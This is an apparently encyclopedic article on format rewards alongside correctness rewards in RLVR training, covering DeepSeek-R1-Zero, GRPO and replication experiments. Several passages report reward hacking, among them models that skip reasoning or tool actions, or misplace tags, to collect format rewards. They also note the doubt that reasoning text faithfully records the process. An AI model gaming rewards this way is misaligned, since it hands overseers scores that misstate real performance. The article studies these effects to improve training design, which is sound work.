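# Format rewards alongside correctness rewards in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

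## What a format reward is and where it came from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a coding task with test cases. The model writes a response, the program scores it, and training makes responses that scored well more likely. The score for a correct final answer is called the accuracy reward. Many projects add a format reward, a separate score for output that follows a prescribed structure, whether or not the answer is correct. Most often, the structure puts the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another.

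The practice spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simpler of the paper's two models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to solve competition mathematics from a correctness reward and a format reward, without first imitating any worked solutions. Later projects have mostly either copied this reward design or disputed it.

### Training on answers a program can check

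The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the training that follows pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, already an established method, a separate neural network called the reward model learns which responses people prefer and then scores the output of the model being trained. *Tulu 3* kept this method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, a deterministic program that returns a binary signal. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to both *Tulu 3* and DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath (2024).

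In each training step, the model answers each problem in a batch several times, choosing words with some randomness so that its attempts differ. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form a group. A program gives every rollout a reward. The trainer then updates the model's parameters to make rollouts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The next step uses new problems. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 rollouts per step.

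"Did well" needs a yardstick. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, takes it from the group itself. If the *G* rollouts for a problem have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

or in words, its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage means that the update reinforces the rollout, a negative one that it discourages it, and the size sets how strongly.

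If accuracy is the only reward, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and one rollout in a group of four is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If two of the four are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A right rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are right. If a fraction *p* of the rollouts is right, each right one gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 3.87 when one rollout in 16 is right.

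When all the rollouts are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is then zero too, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, and the advantages come out as zero. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal *Nature*, describes the case where every guess is wrong: "There is no learning signal whatsoever." RLVR therefore needs a starting model that already gets some of the problems right some of the time. A format reward changes this a little, because rollouts that are all wrong may still differ in layout. Their rewards then differ too, but only according to how well they follow the format.

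GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an additional network, the value model, which predicts from a partial response what reward the finished one will earn. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the work, the DeepSeek team raises two objections to this. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, which adds to the memory and computation needed. The prediction is also hard to make when a long response may later revise or contradict its opening. GRPO does without the value model but keeps two limits on the update, a clip on how much any one rollout's change in probability can count and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

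The formula gives the whole rollout a single advantage, so training pushes the tags, the false starts and the final answer in the same direction, whether or not they helped earn the reward.

### The set-up of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning it had learned from a large body of text but had not been tuned to follow instructions. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. DeepSeek skipped it and applied RLVR directly, an approach called zero RL. The team argued that human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn, so imitating them may limit exploration. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to the first version of the paper. The later version reports 77.9% for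 the finished model.

A base model only continues text, so the prompt has to look like the beginning of a text that a solution would naturally complete. DeepSeek's template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first thinks the problem through and then gives the answer. The reasoning goes inside think tags and the answer inside answer tags, and the template shows this pattern once with placeholder text. The problem comes next, then a label for the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The team deliberately asked only for this structure, because an instruction to reflect or to prefer some problem-solving strategy would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning produced on its own.

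The format starts as an instruction in the prompt, which a base model may or may not follow. DeepSeek then used rules to compute both the format reward and the correctness reward.

For the accuracy reward, DeepSeek used 26,000 maths questions, each with a number, an expression or an equation as its reference answer. An answer scored 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The team left out proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. For coding problems, the checker ran the model's program against test cases. The checker has to find a maths answer before it can compare it with the reference, so the model had to put its final answer in a specified form, for example inside a box (a typesetting command that draws a frame around the result). The accuracy reward therefore contains a small format requirement of its own, since a right answer that the checker cannot find scores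 0. This requirement is easy to confuse with the format reward, but meeting it earns nothing if the answer is wrong.

The format reward also checked that the reasoning was between an opening and a closing think tag. DeepSeek's description mentions only the think tags, although the template also asks for answer tags. In the training system, one module for rule-based rewards ran the format checker, the answer matcher and the code executor.

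The team didn't use neural reward models at this stage because of reward hacking, where a model produces output that scores well but isn't what the designers wanted. Elsewhere in the same project, when they used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. Rules are harder to exploit this way than neural networks, but they can still be exploited, and a rule that looks only for tags checks very little of the output.

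The total reward was the sum of the two terms, with the same weight on each:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The format and accuracy rewards are added together. If each is either 1 or 0, a right answer with its reasoning in tags scores 2, a wrong answer without tags scores 0, and a wrong answer with tags scores 1, the same as a right answer without them. Whether that tie does any harm in practice depends on how quickly the model learns to use the tags, because once every rollout has them, the format reward is the same across the group and no longer affects the advantage.

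### The reasons for the term, and the missing experiment

*DeepSeek-R1* gives three connected reasons for the format reward. It marks the reasoning off explicitly from the rest of the output, makes the model more interpretable, and helps with later analysis. All three reasons concern people who read or process the output, not whether the tags improve the answers.

The first and the last are easy to accept. A clean boundary lets a program separate the reasoning from the answer, which was useful to DeepSeek. When the team had other models judge DeepSeek-R1's open-ended answers, for instance, it gave them only the final summary so that the length of the reasoning would not affect their judgment.

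Kambhampati doubts that the text between the tags corresponds to a step-by-step solution at all. He argues, as Science News reports, that because the reward depends on the outcome, training reinforces every token in a successful rollout, including those in tangents and dead ends. Such training gives no particular reason to expect the text to be a faithful record of the process. The format reward does not give one either, because it checks that a labelled stretch of text exists, not what the text contains. The tags usefully show a reader of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output which part is meant as reasoning, but neither reward tests whether that part explains the answer.

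The team's description of the design is also slightly inconsistent. In the introduction to the current version of the paper, they describe the reward as based solely on the correctness of the final answer, but in the section on rewards they add the format term. They most likely regarded the tags as a minor requirement that constrains where the reasoning goes, not what it contains. The introduction fairly reflects that intent but misstates how the reward is calculated, since with equal weights and binary scores the format term makes up half of the highest reward a rollout can get.

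Neither DeepSeek's paper nor its *Nature* supplement reports an ablation of the format reward, meaning a second training run that leaves it out. The success of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore evidence that the format and correctness rewards work together, but not that the model needed the format reward or that this reward was harmless. DeepSeek did report an ablation of the language-consistency reward, which measures the proportion of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. The team introduced that reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's successor because DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to mix languages. On a model with 7 billion parameters, consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and held steady with it. With the reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, which the team accepted in exchange for more readable output.

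IFEval scores suggest that a model can learn one layout thoroughly without getting better at following requests about layout in general. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions, many about the form of the output, and a program can check whether the model followed them. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 58.6%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 46.6% after all its training. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the format reward from everything else that changed. The full DeepSeek-R1, which had further fine-tuning on instruction-following data, reached 83.3%.

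The format reward came back in the training of that second model, DeepSeek-R1. Training began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand long worked solutions, followed by a first stage of reinforcement learning and another round of fine-tuning. A second reinforcement learning stage then mixed reasoning problems with general requests such as creative writing, editing and role-play. The reasoning problems kept the rule-based rewards. General requests have no reference answer, so the team scored them with reward models trained on ranked responses and added the format reward to that score. The tags had a clearer purpose here than in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The harmlessness score covered the whole response, including the reasoning, but the helpfulness score was meant to depend only on the final summary, which a system can score separately only if it can tell where the reasoning ends.

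### What the recipe left open

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results and found that some used both accuracy and format rewards, while others used accuracy rewards alone. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, still has the reasoning in think tags and the answer in a box, but its reward is binary and depends only on whether the answer is correct.

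DeepSeek weighted the format and accuracy rewards equally but gave no comparison with other weights. According to the survey, the format reward is usually 1 for correct formatting and 0 or −1 for deviations, the same scale as the accuracy reward. However, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the ratio between the two rewards in the update can differ from the one the designer set.

Models can game the check. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models that earned a reward for correct answers between answer tags. Some of their responses gave the answer at the start, without detailed reasoning, and others put the reasoning outside the tags meant for it.

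## What each reward teaches when it is used alone

DeepSeek never reported a run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with only one of its two rewards, but other groups have trained other models that way, with results that look contradictory. A format reward alone brought one maths model within two points of the same model trained on correct answers, but it eliminated nearly all of a much smaller model's accuracy. An accuracy reward alone can either teach the format or weaken it, depending on how the checker finds the answer.

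### Format alone on models that already know maths

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how far training can go without reference answers. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A program extracts the contents of the box, cleans them up and passes them to SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. The rollout scores 1 if the contents parse as mathematics and 0 otherwise; think tags play no part in this format reward. A fraction or an equation therefore passes whether or not it answers the question. An empty box fails, as does an invalid expression such as "x +* 2".

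The comparison run used the same algorithm (GRPO) and settings, but gave the reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference. The two accuracy curves were close for about 15 steps, and Xin and colleagues report that roughly 85% of the improvement came in those steps. The format-only run then barely improved, even after 100 steps. With a format-only reward, GRPO should stall once every rollout in a group has a valid box.

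The stall hurt accuracy less than one might expect. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023) after training on the DeepScaleR dataset. The last column is the gain from the format reward divided by the gain from the accuracy reward.

| Starting model | Before | Format only | Accuracy only | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 87% |
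| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (based on Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models got most of the gain from the format reward alone, and the Llama and Mistral derivatives got about half. DeepSeek-Math scored only 1.0% on MATH-500 before training. For a maths model, such a low score seems to reflect unreadable answers more than a lack of mathematical ability, and the format reward fixed this just as well as the accuracy reward did. Small gaps in the table mean little because AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the three-benchmark average by 1.1 points.

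In a second measurement by Xin and colleagues, on MATH-500 with some randomness in sampling, 87.3% of the untrained 7B model's responses passed the format check and 61.7% were correct. Format-only training raised these figures to 96.3% and 70.1%, and accuracy-only training raised them to 95.0% and 74.0%. If every correct response also passed the check, accuracy among the passing responses was 70.7% (61.7 / 87.3) before training, 72.8% after format-only training and 77.9% after accuracy-only training. So the format reward mostly made more answers readable, while the accuracy reward also made the readable answers more accurate. The accuracy reward taught the format almost as well as the format reward did, presumably because an answer has to be readable to be rewarded.

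The untrained model could already solve most of these problems some of the time. Given 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once. Format-only training left that figure unchanged, and accuracy training raised it by 0.4 points. On AIME 2024, format-only training added one problem out of 30 by the same measure, and accuracy training added three.

This effect may not require reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on its own fresh responses that passed the format check, and it reached 71.3% on MATH-500. Fine-tuning on reference solutions instead lowered its score to 51.3%, below where it started. Much of the benefit seems to come from making some of the model's existing habits more frequent.

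The team then added a length reward, given only to responses with the correct format. It rose from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the permitted length, then fell to −1 at the limit. With both rewards and no reference answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8, compared with 53.0 with the correctness reward. Xin and colleagues conclude that this kind of training activates knowledge from pretraining, and they expect limited gains for base models with little such knowledge.

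### The same idea on other model families

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an even weaker check that gave a score of 1 to any response with at least one non-empty box. They also tried plainly wrong reward schemes, such as rewarding only incorrect answers or assigning each reward at random. All of these runs used GRPO on DeepScaleR, with 16 rollouts per problem.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B began at 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps with a single reward, it had gained 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers, 24.1 from rewarding incorrect answers, and 21.4 from random rewards. The format reward added 13.8 points, less than random rewards did.

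The 13.8-point gain is somewhat uncertain. At step 150 the format-only model scored 71.4%, a gain of 22.0 points, but it lost about eight points in the second half of training. Earlier accounts also give different gains for the same experiment. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, listed 19.8 points in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote an abstract that gives 16.4.

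The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B improved clearly with the format reward. Outside the Qwen family, Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models generally stayed flat or got worse under weak rewards of this kind. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a supervised fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, lost accuracy with the format reward.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python when it solves math problems. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python, although the code was never run and the model generated the supposed output itself. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses in ordinary language.

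By step 150 of format-only training, 93% of the responses (466 of 500) contained Python. The model had switched from ordinary language to code on 152 problems, and its accuracy on those problems rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. They accounted for about 83 of the net gain of 110 correct answers across the benchmark.

To test whether the code mattered, the team rewarded only responses that had a box and contained no Python. The format reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while a reward for correct answers under the same ban still worked. The ban had the opposite effect on OLMo2-7B-SFT, which wrote Python in 98% of its responses and was less accurate with it (21.0% correct, against 40.0% without). With the ban in place, the format reward raised its accuracy by 8.9 points. For both models, then, the format reward worked mainly through something other than teaching them to box their answers.

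Repetition is one likely reason that rewarding the box produces more Python. Shao and colleagues observed that the Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating themselves, and that responses with code often avoid this. A response that keeps repeating itself may never reach its final answer, so a reward for the box also favours whichever style tends to finish. In the runs by Xin and colleagues, repetition was high at the start and dropped sharply within 15 steps, which fits this explanation.

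### A small model that lost its accuracy

A small open experiment from June 2026 had a very different outcome. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with half a billion parameters, on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and put its final answer in answer tags, with 42 as the example. The three GRPO runs used different rewards, each with eight rollouts per problem.

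| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only, flexible extraction | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy + 0.3 format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The accuracy column takes the last number in a response as the answer, with or without tags. The accuracy reward was more generous because it used a lenient form of flexible extraction, which gave credit if the right number appeared anywhere, even in the working.

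With the format reward alone, accuracy collapsed almost at once, falling to 0.060 by step 20 as compliance reached 0.968. The experimenter argues that once every response passes, the reward provides no signal to keep accuracy from falling. That can explain why accuracy never recovered, but most of the fall came earlier, while compliance was still climbing and the reward still separated compliant rollouts from non-compliant ones. A likelier cause is that the updates favoured responses that reached the tags quickly, with little working, and a model this small usually needs written steps to get a word problem right. This is a guess from the timing, and confirming it would require checking the responses.

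The accuracy-only run lost the tags because nothing rewarded their use, but this doesn't always happen. In a preliminary trial with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model and the same reward, compliance rose from 0.230 to 0.398. Tag use can rise or fall when the checker doesn't need the tags. The mixed reward kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and most of the compliance, though accuracy fell to 0.223 at step 20 before recovering.

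These results come from one random seed, with 100 training problems and 50 evaluation problems. The format-only run used different hardware from the other two, which is why its starting values differ. The gap between 0.325 and 0.335 is therefore meaningless. The fall from 0.228 to 0.025, which was sustained over four evaluations after the first drop, is too large to be measurement noise within that run, but it might not recur with another seed.

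### Why format training helped one model and ruined another

The checks differ less than their results. Xin and colleagues required a box that parses as mathematics, Shao and colleagues required a box with anything in it, and the GSM8K experiment required a pair of answer tags. A made-up number with no working can pass all three, since even the parsing step only rejects empty and nonsensical boxes.

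What matters more is which responses the model starts to produce in order to pass. Suppose that training only made passing responses more common and changed nothing else. Accuracy would then move towards the accuracy that passing responses had at the start. If the scorer can credit only passing responses, that is

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy before training}}{\text{format compliance before training}}$$

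For Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the sampled measurement by Xin and colleagues, this estimate is the 70.7% worked out above, and the format-only model reached 70.1%. In the set-up of Shao and colleagues, 78.9% of responses had a readable answer, so the estimate is 49.4 / 78.9 = 62.6%. The model reached 63.2% at step 300, though it had scored well above that at step 150, when it was writing more Python.

The GSM8K model does not fit the pattern. At the start of a related run in the same experiment, compliance was 0.417 and accuracy inside the tags was 0.100. Dividing the second by the first gives an estimate of 0.24, but the format-only run ended at 0.025. The estimate is rough because it combines easy and hard problems, but it is nearly ten times the actual result. Training must have moved this model to a much worse kind of response that had been rare before.

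The starting model helps to explain why. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already passed the check 87.3% of the time, usually, it seems, at the end of a worked solution. If every problem had that pass rate, about a third of all groups of eight would pass in full ($0.873^8 \approx 0.34$) and produce no update. Format training on such a model is brief and changes it little. At a compliance of 0.438, almost no group passes in full, so nearly every group pushes the model towards the tags. The half-billion-parameter model was also less capable to begin with, which left it more vulnerable when its style changed.

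The prompt can matter as much as the training. Shao and colleagues tried five prompts on the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got MATH-500 scores from 49.4%, with the model's default prompt, to 68.8%, with a paragraph of Latin placeholder text. The higher score beat the result of 300 steps of format-reward training with the default prompt. The placeholder text raised the share of readable answers only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so tidier answers can't explain most of the difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a related effect with random rewards. An OLMo 2 model trained on strings of random tokens responded differently depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came with them. The prompt in the GSM8K experiment showed a complete tagged answer, and copying it would presumably have satisfied a check for tags.

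The size of the gain also depends on how one measures the baseline. Xin and colleagues report that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.8% on MATH-500 when it always picks the most likely next token, and 61.7% when it samples with some randomness. Format-only training on the MATH training problems raised the first score to 72.8%, a gain of 22.0 points, and the second to 70.1%, a gain of 8.4. Most of the difference between the two gains comes from the baseline. Chandak and colleagues argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, report baseline scores that are too low, which makes the later improvement look too large. The prompt comparison by Shao and colleagues gives this criticism some support, since their format-only result of 63.2% is level with what the untrained model scored with one ordinary maths prompt.

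By the end of the format run on GSM8K, every response had tags, but hardly any of the answers were right, however they were read. A low baseline cannot explain this collapse. The last-number reading gave the untrained model credit for answers outside the tags, so the format run gained no accuracy merely by moving them inside.

### How much of an RLVR gain is format

These experiments have encouraged the view that RLVR mostly teaches models to present answers properly. Lambert wrote in May 2025 that he had come to accept that much of the small-scale open work was "to some extent about formatting". Lyu (2026) cites further support in *Same Answer, New Box*, including a study of single-example training in which a format reward alone recovered most of the gain.

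A format reward can raise accuracy for reasons other than better formatting. In *Spurious Rewards*, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by more than the format reward did, even though they carry no information about format or correctness. When a weak reward nearly matches a good one, the model evidently needed little information from the reward to improve on that benchmark. The size of the gain doesn't show what the model learned. In this case, a large part of it was to reason in Python more often.

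The share of responses without a readable answer limits how much better formatting alone can raise accuracy. In Shao and colleagues' set-up, that share was 21.1% for the untrained model. Perfect formatting could therefore add at most 21.1 points, if all of those answers were correct, and about 13 points if they were correct as often as the rest. Training with the correctness reward added 29.1 points, so at least eight of those points, and more plausibly sixteen, came from better answers. In Xin and colleagues' sampled results, accuracy training raised the score by 12.3 points and made another 7.7% of responses readable. If those responses were correct as often as the readable ones were before training, they added about 5.4 points, a bit under half of the total gain.

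Lyu directly measured how much of the apparent gain in released models was format by scoring the same outputs twice, once with extractors from public code and once with a program that accepts an answer stated in the box or in the text. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each a base model and its RLVR-trained successor, format accounted for 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors, but only 4.0 when the base model got credit for answers it had written in plain text. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, there was almost no format gain with extractors that read the box, because both models already boxed nearly every answer they stated. Format's share of the gain was also close to zero for a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe.

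Lyu's near-zero figure for mathematics seems to conflict with Xin and colleagues' finding that format learning dominates the first 15 steps, possibly because they define format gains differently. Lyu counts a gain as format only if the base model had stated an answer and the extractor missed it. If a model stops looping and states an answer, Lyu counts this as a real improvement, while Xin and colleagues would call it format learning. Finishing a solution is arguably a modest skill, and a user would notice the difference, whereas putting the same answer in a box mostly helps the extractor find it.

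Some of the gain may come from memorised answers rather than better formatting or reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists format-only rewards among those that may push Qwen2.5 towards memorised answers. Tests on newer problems should help to settle this, but the results disagree. Shao and colleagues found that the format reward added 10.3 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which came out after the models, no reward except the one for correct answers added more than 4.5. Xin and colleagues tested on AIME 2025 and two other sets they considered clean, where the average rose from 5.2 to 14.6 with the format reward alone and to 16.3 with the correctness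 reward.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of such gains as an open question, with memorisation, GRPO's clipping and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) also argues that spurious rewards can help where there is no contamination. That debate is mainly about random rewards, whereas a format reward carries information as long as some rollouts fail the check. Xin and colleagues also set up their training so that clipping should have had no effect.

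The claim that RLVR mostly teaches format best fits the conditions in which it was tested, which were short runs on Qwen models with extractors that look for a boxed answer. Even there, it describes the first few dozen steps better than the whole run. In the experiments by Xin and colleagues, format-only training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.7% to 26.7% on AIME 2024 and then produced no further gain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, improved several times as much on the same competition, and better formatting is unlikely to explain a rise that large. Lambert argues that academic projects have used too little computing power to show whether RLVR can teach new behaviour, and that in larger runs it eventually will.

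## Deciding whether a separate format reward is needed

The value of a separate format reward depends on the rest of the set-up, since a model trained with only an accuracy reward sometimes learns to use the prescribed tags and sometimes stops using them. A format reward adds little when the accuracy checker already requires the tags and the model can already produce them. It matters more when a later step relies on structure that the accuracy reward does not check. Two open projects from 2025 left out the format reward and argued against it, but neither ran the experiment that would settle whether DeepSeek's design needs one.

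### The case for leaving it out

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero with as simple a recipe as possible. They applied PPO directly to Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using maths and reasoning problems. A rollout scored 1 if its answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, with no format reward.

The team was surprised that the untrained models often followed the prescribed layout from the prompt alone. The share of responses that did so rose quickly once training began. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that it levelled off at about 60 steps, but they wrongly credit a format reward. The 32-billion-parameter model finished with 48.1% on AIME 2024 and 92.2% on MATH-500, compared with 47.0% and 91.6% for DeepSeek's zero-RL model from the same base. The two projects used different data and algorithms,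 so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, but it shows that a run without a format reward can do well.

Hu and colleagues also warn that complicated reward functions leave room for reward hacking, and they call their minimal design "not only sufficient but optimal". They base the warning on preliminary experiments and don't report a matching run with a format reward, so their evidence supports "sufficient" but not "optimal".

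Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. They trained ten base models from several families with GRPO, and their standard reward was also 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For two models, they compared this reward with a stricter version that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a final answer in a box.

Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under the stricter reward. Its responses quickly grew longer early in training, but its accuracy did not improve. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well for a while, but later lost accuracy and wrote much shorter reasoning. With the standard reward and recipe, Llama's average score across six maths benchmarks had risen from 10.6 to 22.0, and Qwen's from 40.3 to 55.2. Zeng and colleagues conclude that strict formatting discourages exploration because it penalises correct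 attempts by models that can't yet follow the format. They recommend keeping answers checkable without restricting how the model writes them.

*FrameThinker* (2025) gives an example of the hacking that Hu and colleagues warn about. It trains a model to answer questions about long videos, and the model can take actions to inspect particular frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly stopped taking actions. Answering immediately was a safe way to earn the format reward, while a badly written action scored zero.

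To see how this happens, suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct guess is right 25% of the time and always passes the format check. An attempt with actions is well formed 60% of the time, and well-formed attempts are right 70% of the time. On accuracy alone, the guess earns 0.25 on average and the attempt earns 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so training favours the actions. With a format reward of 1 added, the guess earns 1.25 and the attempt earns 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02, so training favours the guess. The project dropped the format reward because a malformed action already ended the rollout and lost the accuracy reward.

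*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a model that earned format rewards while getting the problems wrong. Its fix is to give the format reward only when the answer is correct.

### Format pressure without a format reward

A format reward directly rewards a model for using answer tags. Strict extraction also encourages the tags, but indirectly, because a correct answer earns nothing unless it is inside them. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* has no format reward, but its checker reads the answer only from between the answer tags. A model that solves 40% of the problems earns 0.4 on average if it uses the tags and 0 if it doesn't, which is a strong incentive. Problems it never solves provide no such incentive, because the reward is 0 with or without the tags.

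The prompt helps too. It shows the whole tag pattern, repeats that the answer must go inside answer tags, and ends with an opening think tag, so the model never has to produce that tag itself. The rise in compliance shows that a separate reward was unnecessary when both the prompt and the checker required answer tags. It is only weak evidence about training with flexible extraction, where the small GSM8K model described earlier almost stopped using its tags.

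The table gives the reward for each type of response under four designs. It assumes the format check concerns the place where the answer belongs, such as a box or a pair of answer tags.

| Response | Flexible accuracy only | Strict accuracy only | Strict accuracy plus format reward | Penalty of −1 for bad format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, in the prescribed place | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right, elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
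| Wrong, in the prescribed place | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last column follows the stricter reward in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, assuming that a boxed wrong answer still scored 0. Adding 1 to each of its entries gives the column to its left. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the added constant, so the two designs would train a model identically. When a format fixes where the answer goes, a penalty for breaking it can therefore be equivalent to an additive bonus for following it.

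DeepSeek's format reward was different because it concerned think tags rather than where the answer appeared. At worst, a right answer without the tags scored the same as a wrong answer with them. If missing think tags drew a penalty like the one in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, the right answer would score below the wrong one. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B is therefore a stronger warning about rewards for boxing the answer than about DeepSeek's additive bonus for think tags.

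For example, suppose a weak model generates a group of eight rollouts, the group size that Zeng and colleagues used, and only one has a box, which contains a wrong answer. Two of the other seven are right but give the answer in plain text. With flexible extraction and no penalty, the two right answers each get an advantage of +1.73 and the boxed wrong answer gets −0.58. With the penalty, the boxed wrong answer gets +2.65 and the two right answers each get −0.38, so the update teaches the model to imitate the boxed wrong answer.

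The experiment also seems to change two things at once, since the stricter reward both stops crediting right answers outside the box and scores them below wrong ones. A third run, with strict extraction but no penalty, would separate these effects. The prompt may also have affected the result. The team normally gave Llama-3.1-8B a simple prompt that never mentions a box, because the more complex prompt made weak models produce nonsense early in training. If the penalty run used the simple prompt, the model was unlikely to box its answers, but if it used the complex one, the prompt may have contributed to the collapse.

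Qwen-2.5-7B already followed the format, so the penalty's effect on it needs a different explanation. Some rollouts must still have failed the format check, or the penalty would have had no effect. These were most likely long responses that reached the 8,192-token limit before giving a boxed answer. The standard reward gives such a response 0, the same as any wrong answer, while the penalty gives it −1. That would push the model towards shorter reasoning, which the team observed, but the published description doesn't confirm that truncation was the cause.

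Before RL training, the prompt largely determines how many usable answers a model produces. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models with DeepSeek's template, Qwen's own maths template and the bare question. Without RL training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% over five benchmarks with the bare question, 26.5% with Qwen's template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Llama and DeepSeek base models, by contrast, were more likely to answer the question at all when given a suitable template.

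Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math from each of the three starting points, with a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Given a suitable set of questions, all three runs reached roughly 40%, although the model had started at only 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning can therefore recover the accuracy lost to a badly matched template without a format reward, but the recovery depends on the training data. With DeepSeek's template, the model plateaued at a lower accuracy when it was trained on narrow question sets.

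### What a separate reward can add

A format reward is most justified when something other than the accuracy checker needs the structure. For example, a product may hide the reasoning and show only the answer, or researchers may want to analyse the two separately. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) adds that tags make the reward easier to compute. Strict extraction already provides that benefit, at least for the answer tags, but it doesn't ensure that the model closes its think tag or puts all of its reasoning before the answer.

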